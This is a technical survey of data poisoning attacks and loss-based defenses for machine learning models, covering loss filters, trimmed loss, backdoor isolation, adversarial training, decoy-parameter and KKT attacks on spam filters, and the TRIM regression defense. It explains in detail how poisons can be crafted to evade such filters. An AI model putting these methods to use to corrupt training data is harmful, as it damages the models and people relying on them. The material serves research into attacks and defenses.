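# Adaptive and low-loss data poisoning against loss-based training defenses

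## How training loss is used to defend against poisoned data

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine learning model's training examples, and these examples, called poisons, change what the trained model does. Attackers have many opportunities because companies train many models on web pages, reviews and uploads from strangers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that opening a user account can be enough to insert malicious data. One family of defenses uses the training loss, the number that a training program is designed to reduce.

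A classifier predicts the label y of an input x, such as an image, using a large set of adjustable numbers called the parameters θ. During training, a program goes through the examples many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. The program measures the model's error on each example, called the per-example loss, and adjusts θ slightly to reduce the average loss. Neural networks mostly use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. If a picture is labeled "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If someone has relabeled the same picture "dog" and the model gives "dog" a probability of only 0.02, the loss is about 3.9.

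Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, use the hinge loss instead. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a model score θ·x, the loss is max(0, 1 − y θ·x). With the label +1, a score of 2 gives a loss of 0 and a score of 0.4 gives 0.6, while a score of 2 with the label −1 gives 3. A wrong label stands out under both measures, but only until the model learns it. A large network can eventually fit nearly everything, including wrong labels, so it matters a good deal when a defender measures the losses.

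### What the attacker wants

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups poisoning attacks by goal. An availability attack lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker leaves unmodified. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which the attacker later adds to any input they want misclassified. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with road signs. An availability attack makes the classifier confuse stop signs with speed limit signs in general, a targeted attack makes it misread one particular stop sign, and a backdoor attack makes it misread any stop sign with the trigger.

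An attack that lowers overall accuracy shows up in the metrics that any developer watches, but a targeted attack barely changes them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that a targeted attack leaves no footprint at the level of the data distribution. A backdoored model also behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the attacker may need few poisoned examples to plant the backdoor. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested six backdoor attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Four of the attacks worked almost every time at a poison rate of 0.5%, which is 250 images.

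Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some control the labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker alters only the inputs. Each change must stay within a perturbation budget ε that keeps it hard to notice. For images, a common limit is 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Availability attacks on neural networks have often needed to perturb a large share of the training inputs. Cinà and colleagues consider this very demanding for someone who slips data into a crowd-sourced collection. It is less demanding for people who want to make their own photographs useless for training, because they control all of them.

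### Four uses of the loss

The simplest defense drops the examples with the highest loss. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a defender who trains a model on all the data, scores each example by its loss under that model, discards (say) the worst 5% of each class, and retrains on the rest. A poisoned example that resembles the clean data will hardly change the model, so an effective one has to be different, and a model trained mostly on clean data should fit that example badly. However, the scoring model has also learned from the poisoned examples, which weakens the defense.

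Trimmed loss builds the same assumption into the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the total loss over all n examples. The trimmed version also chooses which examples to count:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here S is a subset containing a fraction α of the data, and ℓ is the per-example loss. Solving this exactly is intractable in general, so the method in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) alternates between selecting the αn examples with the lowest current loss and updating the model on them. An example dropped in one round can return in the next. Shen and Sanghavi prove that the procedure gets close to the true parameters in certain linear settings, provided that α is below the real share of clean data. The proof allows corrupted outputs y but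 assumes the inputs x are uncorrupted, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs both.

Li and colleagues treat low loss, rather than high loss, as the sign of a poisoned example. For each of nine backdoor attacks, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the examples poisoned. The loss on the backdoored examples always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. They attribute this to the trigger acting as a shortcut, since a patch is far easier to recognize than a truck. Attackers want the trigger to be easy to learn, because a harder one needs more poisons. The defense therefore isolates the examples with the lowest loss early in training and then makes the model unlearn them.

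Adversarial training does not rank examples at all. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed it against attackers who perturb inputs at test time, and its objective replaces each example's loss with the worst loss in its neighborhood:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

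The set 𝒮 contains the allowed perturbations δ, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum represents the attack. In practice, the training program starts with a perturbation in 𝒮, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the perturbation back into 𝒮 if it has left, and repeats. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. This method multiplies the computation needed for training and usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test data.

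*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy case to explain why adversarial training should help against poisoned training data. One strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while many weak features average only +0.01 and −0.01. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse every weak feature while barely changing the strong one. Ordinary training relies on the weak features because together they carry a lot of information, so it learns them backwards. Adversarial training with a suitable budget shifts the model's weight to the strong feature, which small changes cannot reverse. The defense therefore assumes that poisons act through fragile features. Because it discards no data, it still makes sense when the attacker has perturbed the entire dataset, where a perfect filter would leave nothing to train on.

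### Two assumptions that point in opposite directions

Filtering and trimming treat high loss as a sign of poisoning, whereas isolation treats low loss as the sign. Researchers have reported evidence for both assumptions from backdoors in CIFAR-10. Shen and Sanghavi found that early in training a network was more accurate on the clean images than on the backdoored ones, while Li and colleagues found the reverse.

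Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the narrow choice of attack in the earlier work, which used only simple patches of the BadNets type (the first backdoor attack on neural networks). This can't fully explain it, because the loss on BadNets poisons also collapsed within two epochs in their own experiments. The amount of poison may explain more. Shen and Sanghavi used 250 backdoored images, while Li and colleagues used about 5,000 at a 10% rate and observed that the loss on poisons falls faster as the rate rises. If so, the same trigger can look badly fitted or suspiciously well fitted depending on how often it occurs, which the attacker chooses.

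Trimming keeps the examples that the model fits best, so when the model fits the poisoned examples first, trimming will discard clean data and keep the poisoned ones.

An attacker can also give poisons an ordinary loss, so that neither defense catches them. If a filter drops the 500 highest-loss examples out of 10,000 and an isolation step sets aside the 100 with the lowest loss, these poisons stay among the remaining 9,400. Their loss has to be ordinary whenever a defense measures it, which may be after a full training run for one defense and after a few epochs for the other. The poisons also have to remain effective, and the sources disagree about how well they can. Koh and colleagues found that poisons need not have high loss under the model they produce. Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor that is slow to learn is weak. They concede that an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge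 of the defense, could keep the loss of its poisons above their threshold, but they knew of no way to do this without control over the training procedure.

### What the attacker knows, and who moves first

To place a poisoned example in the middle of the loss ranking, an attacker has to predict the ranking, and how well they can do so depends on what they know. Cinà and colleagues list three things an attacker may know: the clean training data, the model, and the test inputs to be misclassified. The model includes the architecture, the training algorithm, hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and the initial parameter values. An attacker may also know the defense, which experimenters can easily leave out of the list.

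NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge white-box, one with little or no knowledge black-box, and anything in between gray-box. An attacker without access to the victim's model usually trains a surrogate model and crafts poisons against it, hoping they will also work on the victim's. These labels are coarse, and recent papers assume quite different levels of knowledge. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the data, the features, the model and the objective, but not the defense. The poisons still evaded the defense, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. *TraceGuard* (2026) considers one attacker who knows the architecture, the objective, the data sources and any public defenses, and another who has complete knowledge of the defense being tested. The attacker in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning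 Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) even knows the parameter values at every training step, with the order of the examples held fixed.

That last kind of knowledge amounts to having the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the shuffling of the data. Assuming the attacker has the seed suits a worst-case proof, but a real attacker rarely will, and so needs poisons that work across many possible training runs. This is why some attackers optimize against several surrogate models at once.

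Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense, following the old security principle that a system should not depend on secrecy. They add that determined attackers can often reverse-engineer the details. Experience with test-time attacks supports this assumption. NIST reports that one team got around 13 published defenses with attacks designed specifically for them.

The defender has one advantage, which is that the attacker normally has to commit to the poisons before the defender decides how to train. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on this order of moves. It studies tools that perturb people's photographs so that face recognition models trained on them will fail. The "attacker" here is the person protecting their pictures. Once someone scrapes a photograph, its perturbation can't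 change, but the trainer can wait for better methods and apply them to the old data. Fawkes, a tool released in July 2020, no longer protected people whose pictures went into a recognition model published in March 2021. At test time the order is reversed, because the defender fixes a model and the attacker then adapts to it.

How much the defender gains from moving second depends on the attacker's goal. If the attack lowers accuracy, the defender can see the problem and has a reason to try another training method. But a backdoored model shows normal accuracy, so the defender may deploy it long before a better defense exists. The advantage is also small if the defender runs the same published training recipe every month, because the attacker then in effect moves second.

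### Poisoning as a two-level optimization

These pieces fit into one mathematical problem. Write D_c for the clean data and D_p for the poisons. The attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p\in\mathcal{A}}\ G(\theta^{*})\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The set 𝒜 contains the poisons available to the attacker, given the poison rate, the perturbation budget and any control over labels. The right-hand side represents the defender's training, which finds the parameters θ* with the lowest loss on the combined data. The function G measures the attacker's success. In an availability attack, G is the model's loss on clean test data. In a targeted attack, G is high when the model gives the chosen input the attacker's label, and in a backdoor attack, when it gives that label to inputs with the trigger. For both of these attacks, the attacker usually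 adds a term that rewards normal behavior on all other inputs. The two levels conflict because the attacker can influence the parameters only through a training procedure designed to fit the data well.

As written, the formula describes an attacker who expects no defense. An adaptive attacker changes the right-hand side to match what the defender will do. For the high-loss filter, Koh and colleagues sum only over examples that survive the filter, and they compute the filter from clean and poisoned data together, so D_p also shifts the threshold for what counts as anomalous. The poison's effect on the filter can be large. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter based on distance instead of loss on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. When the filter used the true class averages, no attack could push the error above roughly 7%. When it estimated those averages from data with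 30% poison added, the error reached 40%. For trimmed loss, the right-hand side becomes the double minimum over θ and S, and for adversarial training it becomes the min-max objective.

Attackers can rarely solve the problem exactly, because testing each candidate set of poisons requires a complete training run, and a neural network would need thousands of these runs. They instead approximate the solution, for example by simulating only a few training steps or by choosing poisons whose gradient (the direction in which they push the parameters) matches the one the attacker wants. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats most known attacks as approximations of this kind. When an attack fails, the defense may be sound or the approximation may have been poor. Only an attack that includes the actual defense in the formula begins to distinguish between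 these explanations.

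## Linear classifiers: poisons with low loss under the model they produce

Koh and colleagues included the defense in the attacker's optimization problem for a linear support vector machine, a simple model that sorts examples into two classes. Their main test case was a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron. Each email is represented by its counts of about 5,100 words. The filter multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results, and uses the sign of the total to classify the email as spam or non-spam. When trained on clean data, it misclassifies 3% of the test emails.

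The attacker may add up to 3% extra emails (about 124), with any word counts and either label, but can't change or remove the existing ones. The goal is to raise the overall test error, so this is an availability attack. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test emails and the training procedure. They also know the five filters the defender might use, but not which one the defender will choose, so the same poisons have to get past all five.

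| Filter | What the filter scores |
|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the example to the average of its class |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Hinge loss under a model trained on all the data |
| SVD | The part of the example that lies outside the main directions of variation in the data |
| k-nearest neighbors | Distance to the fifth-nearest example |

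With the loss filter, the defender uses a first model to compute the loss of all 4,261 emails, including the poisons, then removes the 5% of each class with the highest loss and retrains. Unlike trimmed loss, the loss filter selects emails only once. The other four filters work the same way but use a different score. Each filter removes about 213 emails, well over the number the attacker added, so a filter that ranked the poisons highest would remove most or all of them.

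Clustering the poisons defeats some of these filters. If an attacker puts six identical emails in one spot, each has five neighbors at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbor filter scores all six as perfectly normal, however far they are from every genuine email. A large enough cluster can also become one of the main directions of variation, which lowers its SVD score. Clustering also helps against the loss filter, because a model that fits one poison in the cluster fits them all, which reduces its training loss more than fitting a stray point would.

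The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade this way, since 3% of the data can barely move a class average. But that stability also lets the attacker estimate the cutoffs from the clean data and search only among points inside them. The loss filter has no such fixed boundary, because its cutoff depends on the trained model, which depends on the poisons, which the attacker hasn't chosen yet.

### Where the earlier attack went wrong

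The attack that Koh and colleagues started from is the min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues. To avoid the cost of optimizing the test loss directly, it replaces that loss with the loss on the training data, poisons included. Let L stand for average loss and ε for the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Loss is never negative, so

$$L(\theta;D_c)\ \le\ L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon\,L(\theta;D_p)$$

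The attacker now tries to raise the right-hand side while the defender's training lowers it. Because both sides act on the same quantity, standard methods can solve the resulting game. At each step, the attacker's program finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poisons, and adjusts the model slightly to better fit the clean data and the new point.

Steinhardt and colleagues designed the procedure mainly to certify defenses. Along with the poisons, it computes an approximate upper limit on the test loss that any attack could cause. This limit depends on having enough training data for training and test loss to be close, and on the filter not removing important clean examples. The procedure also worked well as an attack against filters based on distance. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews to be classified as positive or negative, 3% poison raised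 the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class averages, which no real defender would know.

However, the right-hand side of the inequality can be large even when the model fits the clean data well. If the poisons have an average loss of 5, then at ε = 0.03 they add 0.15 to the total, but the fit to the clean data may be no worse. This is a real risk when there are few poisons, because a model often does better to fit them badly than to distort its fit to everything else. Such poisons do little harm, and defenses discard them because their loss is high. Koh and colleagues ran the older min-max attack on Enron, with some improvements for handling word counts, and it reached a test error of only 10.0% against the loss filter.

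### Decoy parameters

Koh and colleagues solved this by choosing the defender's final model in advance. They call its weights decoy parameters, θ_decoy. A good decoy makes many errors on the test data but has a low loss on the clean training data. The training loss must be low because the clean emails outnumber the poisons by more than thirty to one, so training will not produce a model that fits the clean emails badly.

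The attacker then adds only points with low loss under the decoy model. If the attack succeeds, the model the defender uses to score the data will be close to the decoy, and the poisons will have low loss under it too. The filter still has to discard 5% of each class, so it discards clean emails.

Suppose that a model has only two features, its current weights are (1, 0), and the decoy is (0.6, −0.8). The attacker is considering two points with the label +1, both about the same distance from the origin:

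| Point | Score now | Loss now | Score under decoy | Loss under decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | −2 | 3 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| (−0.5, −2) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0 |

The older attack selects the first point because its current loss is higher. But even if the defender's model matched the decoy exactly, that point would still have a loss of 2.2, and the filter would probably discard it. The defender's model fits the second point badly now, but would fit it perfectly once the attack had worked.

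It also pulls the model the right way. To reduce the hinge loss on a badly fitted point, a training step moves the weights along yx, here (−0.5, −2). A step of 0.1 takes them from (1, 0) to (0.95, −0.2), and the decoy lies in the direction (−0.4, −0.8). This isn't a lucky choice of numbers. Because hinge loss is convex (its graph never dips below a tangent), any point satisfies

$$-\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{decoy}}-\theta)\ \ge\ \ell(\theta)-\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}})$$

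The left-hand side measures how strongly a training step on the point moves the weights toward the decoy, so training on a point with high loss now and low loss under the decoy always moves them in that direction. In the example, the left-hand side is 1.8 and the right-hand side is 1.5.

The pull stops when the point's score reaches 1, because the hinge loss is zero for scores of 1 or more. On the straight line from (1, 0) to the decoy, this happens five-sixths of the way along. But Koh and colleagues found that attacks could succeed without reaching their decoy, and that aiming for a very damaging decoy that was unreachable sometimes did more harm than reaching a modest one.

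To find decoys, they first train a model on the clean data. They pick out the test examples that this model fits worst, flip their labels, add several copies of each to the clean data, and train again. The resulting weights are a candidate decoy. The flipped examples serve only to find it, and the attacker doesn't have to slip them into the defender's data. Training on them pushes up the test error, while the loss on the clean data stays within a limit. Leaving regularization aside, and writing θ_c for the clean model and D_flip for the flipped copies,

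$$L(\theta_{\text{decoy}};D_c)\ \le\ L(\theta_c;D_c)+\frac{|D_{\text{flip}}|}{|D_c|}\,L(\theta_c;D_{\text{flip}})$$

If the copies amount to 10% of the clean data and the clean model's average loss on them is 0.5, the decoy's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.05 above the optimum. The clean model's loss on the copies tends to be small, because an example that fits badly under its true label usually fits well under the opposite one. Koh and colleagues varied the number of copies and the cutoff for "fits worst" to produce 99 candidate decoys for Enron, and kept 48.

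### Three ways to compute the poisons

Koh and colleagues built three attacks, two of which use decoys. The influence attack does without them and improves the poisons by gradient ascent. After training a model on the current data, it estimates how the test loss would change if a poison x̃ moved slightly:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial \tilde x}=-\,g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^{2}\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\hat\theta\,\partial\tilde x}$$

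The last factor is how moving the poison changes its pull on the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse translates that pull into a change in the trained weights θ̂. The vector g, the gradient of the test loss, turns the change in weights into a change in test loss. The program moves the poison in the direction that raises the test loss, returns it to the allowed region if it leaves, retrains the model and repeats. The calculation with H⁻¹ is slow when there are thousands of weights, and the search can get stuck at a mediocre solution. The attack also has no explicit way to keep the poisons' loss low. It depends on clustering to get them past the loss filter, and Koh and colleagues admit that this involves some luck.

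The KKT attack takes its name from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the minimum of an optimization problem. At the minimum of the training loss, all the pulls on the weights cancel out. The attacker therefore looks for poisons whose pull cancels that of the clean data exactly at the decoy. With one poison location per class, x̃₊ and x̃₋, the problem is

$$\min_{\tilde x_+,\,\tilde x_-,\,\varepsilon_+,\,\varepsilon_-}\ \big\|\,g_c-\varepsilon_+\tilde x_+ +\varepsilon_-\tilde x_- +\lambda\,\theta_{\text{decoy}}\big\|_2^2$$

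Here g_c is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison with each label, and λ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. The poisons must stay inside the filters' cutoffs and have a low loss under the decoy. They must also still pull on the weights at the decoy, so their scores can't exceed 1 for the positive label or fall below −1 for the negative one. The point (−0.5, −2) from the example fails this condition because its score is 1.3, while (−0.5, −1.5) passes with a score of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1. Once the attacker fixes the split between positive and negative poisons, the problem is convex and a standard solver quickly finds the best poisons. The attack tries seven splits for each decoy.

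Two locations are enough because a support vector machine depends only on the sum of the pulls. For example, two positive poisons at (0, −1.2) and (−1, −1.8) score 0.96 and 0.84 under the decoy (0.6, −0.8), so both still pull, and their pulls add up to (−1, −3). Two copies of their average, (−0.5, −1.5), give the same sum. The average also passes the filters if the allowed region for the class is convex, meaning any point between two allowed points is allowed too. The same replacement works for any number of positive poisons, and separately for the negative ones. Koh and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression as well. The proof treats the filters' cutoffs as fixed, but in practice they shift when the poisons move. This shift tends to help the attacker, since filters are usually less likely to flag clustered points.

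The improved min-max attack keeps the older game but adds the decoy condition to the search for the next poison:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\tfrac{\lambda(1+\varepsilon)}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2+L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon\max_{\substack{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in\mathcal F\\ \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};\tilde x,\tilde y)\le\tau}}\ell(\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)\Big]$$

The set 𝓕 contains the points inside the other filters' cutoffs, and τ, which Koh and colleagues set to 0.25, is the highest loss that a poison may have under the decoy. Each step considers both labels, so the attacker doesn't have to try different splits between them. This makes the attack practical with more than two classes, where the number of useful locations grows quickly, up to 90 for ten classes. But the attack uses training loss in place of test loss, so it suits only attacks on overall accuracy. The influence and KKT attacks can also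 target a few chosen test examples.

All three attacks need whole-number word counts, since no email contains a word 1.3 times. Koh and colleagues round a count of 1.3 up to 2 with probability 0.3 and down to 1 otherwise. This keeps the average at 1.3 but scatters the cluster, so they include two or three copies of each rounded email. Rounding also moves emails away from the class average. For example, a count of 0.5 adds 0.25 to an email's squared length before rounding and 0.5 on average afterwards, so the attack allows for this increase when it checks the L2 cutoff.

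### What the filters stopped

The two attacks with decoys did the most damage on Enron. The table gives the test error with 3% poison, first for an attacker who knows the test emails and then for one who must use the training emails instead. It also gives the time each attack took to reach an error of 17%.

| Attack | Error, test emails known | Error, test emails unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
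| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Improved min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one that used a graphics processor, and IMDB was too large for it. The other two attacks ran on IMDB, where the error rose from 12% to 29%.

Older attacks did much worse against the same filters. An attack that only flips labels raised the Enron error by 2 percentage points, even though it faced only the L2 filter and could choose its examples from the test set. An earlier influence attack, which adjusts each poison separately and so leaves them spread out, reached at most 11% error against the loss and SVD filters. The min-max attack without decoys reached 10.0%. Someone who tested the loss filter only against these attacks would have concluded that it holds the Enron error to about 11%, less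 than half the error that the improved min-max attack causes.

Some datasets were much more resistant. The influence attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, and had almost no effect on handwritten ones and sevens. On all ten digits, the improved min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and 15.2% against the L2 filter. Steinhardt and colleagues had already certified that the two-class image tasks resist small amounts of poison, so better attacks could not have changed those two results much.

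A later attack gives some idea of how many poisons an attack on the digits would need. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) also start from a target model, but at each step they add the point whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target. In the example above, the difference is 0.8 for (−2, 0) and 1.5 for (−0.5, −2), so this rule picks the second point, which has the lower loss under the target, without a separate threshold. They prove that for convex losses, with suitable regularization, the trained model approaches the target as the number of poisons grows. The attack used 1,737 poisons to raise the error on ones and sevens to about 5%. They calculate that no attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 874, which is 6.7% of the clean data and more than twice what Koh and colleagues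 allowed. Another model with the same error might need fewer, but these experiments had no filter, and a filter could raise the number needed.

Their comparison also shows how much the KKT attack depends on the hinge loss. On support vector machines for the image tasks, the two attacks did similar damage. On logistic regression, where the KKT problem is no longer convex, the KKT attack left accuracy on the dog and fish photographs at 99.5% with 181 poisons, while the newer attack reduced it to 72.5%. The theorem about two locations also covers logistic regression, so two good locations exist, but they may still be hard to find.

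Koh and colleagues suspected that text was so much easier to attack than images because the text datasets have more dimensions and less clearly separated classes. Steinhardt and colleagues pointed to irrelevant words, which give the attacker more freedom without helping the model tell the classes apart. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave these explanations theoretical support in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They prove that, for data from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, a linear model can resist poisoning without any defense if the classes are far apart, vary little, and leave only a small set of permitted poison points. A filter helps by shrinking that set, but it can't separate classes that overlap.

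### When the attacker guesses wrong about the training

As the table shows, not knowing the test emails weakens the influence attack most, since that attack optimizes for those emails directly. Koh and colleagues also varied the defender's training without telling the attacker. In one experiment, the defender made only one pass through the data instead of training until the loss stopped falling. In another, the defender used the logistic loss where the attacker expected the hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against the L2, slab, SVD and nearest-neighbor filters, but the loss filter significantly reduced the damage.

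The decoy method relies on predicting the model that does the scoring. The distance filters depend only on where the poisons are, which doesn't change when the defender trains differently. The loss filter depends on how well a particular model fits the poisons, so a wrong guess about the model can push a poison over the cutoff. This is the best evidence for the loss filter, but a defender can't rely on it for long. Koh and colleagues recommend that an attacker who is unsure of the training procedure aim for an even lower loss under the decoy, though the poisons then do less damage.

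The attacker prepared poisons for a regularization strength of λ = 0.09, while the defender used values between 0.009 and 0.9. With the L2 filter, stronger regularization generally increased the test error, even though it limits how much any single example can change the model. A model with small weights has less freedom to fit both the clean emails and the poisons, so it fits the clean emails less well. At the weakest setting, the error from the influence attack fell below 10%, but the min-max attack still caused 22% error.

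Stronger regularization had a mixed effect on attacks against the loss filter. It moved the defender's model away from the one the attacker had predicted, and the filter caught some poisons it would otherwise have missed. But the min-max attack at first became more effective as λ rose above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect that the attack's strict loss threshold left some room for error. They suggest that defenders consider weaker regularization than they would normally choose, but this advice may not apply widely. As they note, Demontis and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers with less regularization were easier to poison. Those experiments had no filters and used small training sets, with as few as 500 examples in one case.

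### Limits of the evidence

These results come from linear models, whose training loss has a single lowest value that the attacker can calculate. A neural network's final weights depend on the random seed, so the attacker has no single set of weights to aim for. An attacker can still move poisons along the gradient of the test loss, as the influence attack does, but Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would still work on neural networks. Decoys are also harder to use, because many networks fit the clean data about equally well and the attacker can't be sure which one training will find.

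The attacker in the main experiments also knew more than most real ones would. To reach 24% error on Enron, the attacker needed to know the clean emails, the test emails and the training procedure. When the attacker used training emails in place of the test emails, the error was still 19.0%, which suggests that knowing the test emails matters less than one might expect. No experiment removed several kinds of knowledge at once. However, Koh and colleagues computed the poisons on the assumption that the filter removes no clean data, so they never tried the further option of making the filter remove the most useful clean emails.

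A person reading the emails might notice poisons that the filters miss. The attacker chooses the labels freely, so a poisoned email labeled as spam need not look like spam to a reader. The poisons are also lists of word counts that an optimizer selected, so someone would have to turn them into text, and many would contain nearly the same odd collection of words. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, since the attacker can vary each copy slightly. Reading a random sample might help, particularly if poisons make up 3% of the data, because a sample of 100 emails would contain about three.

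Koh and colleagues expect that more sophisticated automatic filters would stop their current attacks, but they doubt that a more accurate description of normal data would be enough. Even if a defender knew the true distribution perfectly, an attacker could plan a set of emails that are each plausible but together shift the averages, because the filter checks them one at a time.

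## Linear regression: when trimming keeps the poison and drops clean data

The loss filter that Koh and colleagues attacked scores each example once. Repeating the process might work better, because refitting the model without the highest-loss examples should make the remaining poison easier to detect. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in TRIM, a defense for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. For an input x, the model predicts w·x + b. The residual is the true number y minus the prediction, and the loss is the residual squared.

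Unlike a class label, a regression target y can be slightly wrong, so an attacker who controls it can choose how far each poison point lies from the clean data.

### How TRIM works

The defender has N points and must tell TRIM how many of them, n, are clean. TRIM first fits a line to n points picked at random. It then computes the residuals of all N points, refits the line to the n points with the smallest residuals, and repeats these steps until the loss stops falling. This is trimmed loss in its simplest setting, and it alternates between selecting and fitting in the same way as the method Shen and Sanghavi studied.

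TRIM always stops, but it can stop at the wrong subset. Neither refitting nor swapping selected points for ones with smaller residuals can raise the loss on the selected points, and there are only finitely many subsets, so the loss must eventually stop falling. Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen rounds.

Suppose the clean points are (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), which lie exactly on y = x, and the attacker adds (10,5). A least-squares fit to all five gives y = 0.46x + 0.73. The table shows how far each point lies from that line and from the line refitted after trimming one point.

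| Point | Distance, all five fitted | Distance, after trimming and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (1,1) | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| (2,2) | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| (3,3) | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| (10,5), the poison | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The poison is so far to the right that it pulls the line close to itself. The worst-fitted point is then (3,3), so trimming drops it. Without (3,3), the line fits the poison even better and (3,3) even worse, so the next round drops (3,3) again and the procedure stops. The four kept points have a mean squared error of 0.15, while the four clean points would have given zero. The procedure is stuck in a local minimum, because neither refitting the line nor reselecting the points lowers the error.

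TRIM starts from a random four of the five points. If those are the four clean points, it fits y = x immediately and excludes the poison, which is 5 units off that line. The other four possible starts all end with TRIM keeping the poison and dropping a clean point, (3,3) in three cases and (0,0) in one.

With five points, a defender could try every start and keep the result with the lowest loss. But with 80 clean points and 20 poisons, a random start has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of avoiding every poison. TRIM only needs a start clean enough to lead to the right line, but the defender can't tell from the procedure whether it had one.

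### What the theorem covers

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage, which holds however the attacker chooses the poisons. Let θ̂ be the best possible solution of the trimmed problem, θ_c the model trained on the clean data D_c alone, and p the number of poisons. Then some set D′ of n − p clean points satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(D';\hat\theta)\ \le\ \frac{n}{n-p}\;L(D_c;\theta_c)$$

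where MSE is the mean squared error and L is the training loss. The proof is short. The clean data are one of the subsets TRIM could choose, so the best subset has a loss no higher than theirs. At most p of its n points are poisons, which leaves at least n − p clean ones. Their total squared error can't exceed that of the whole subset, and averaging over n − p points instead of n gives the factor. If the attacker adds one poison for every five clean points, the factor is 1.25.

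However, the bound applies to the global minimum, and TRIM may stop at a local one, as Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the bound's right-hand side is zero, so the best solution must pass exactly through at least three clean points, but the line where TRIM gets stuck passes through none.

The bound also excludes p of the clean points, so the model's error on them can be arbitrarily large. Suppose three clean points lie at (0,0) and one at (1,1), and the attacker adds (1,−1). The lines y = x and y = −x each fit four of the five points perfectly. The line y = −x is therefore a global minimum and satisfies the theorem, but it slopes the wrong way. Jagielski and colleagues argue that when there are few poisons, the excluded points should fit about as well as the others because they come from the same distribution. That would be reasonable if the points were excluded at random,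 but the attacker influences which ones are.

### The original tests

The designers tested TRIM on doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices, with 1,400 records from each dataset and poison rates from 4% to 20%. Their strongest attack adjusts the poisons by gradient ascent to raise the error of an undefended regression. It multiplied the mean squared error by up to 156. At 20% poison, it changed the predicted Warfarin dose by 139% for the median patient under one type of regression.

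With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the clean model's in nearly every case, and in one case it was 6% lower. TRIM took about 0.02 seconds to run on the house price data. Older methods did far worse. Huber regression limits the influence of large residuals by counting them linearly instead of squaring them, but in one case its error was more than three times the undefended model's.

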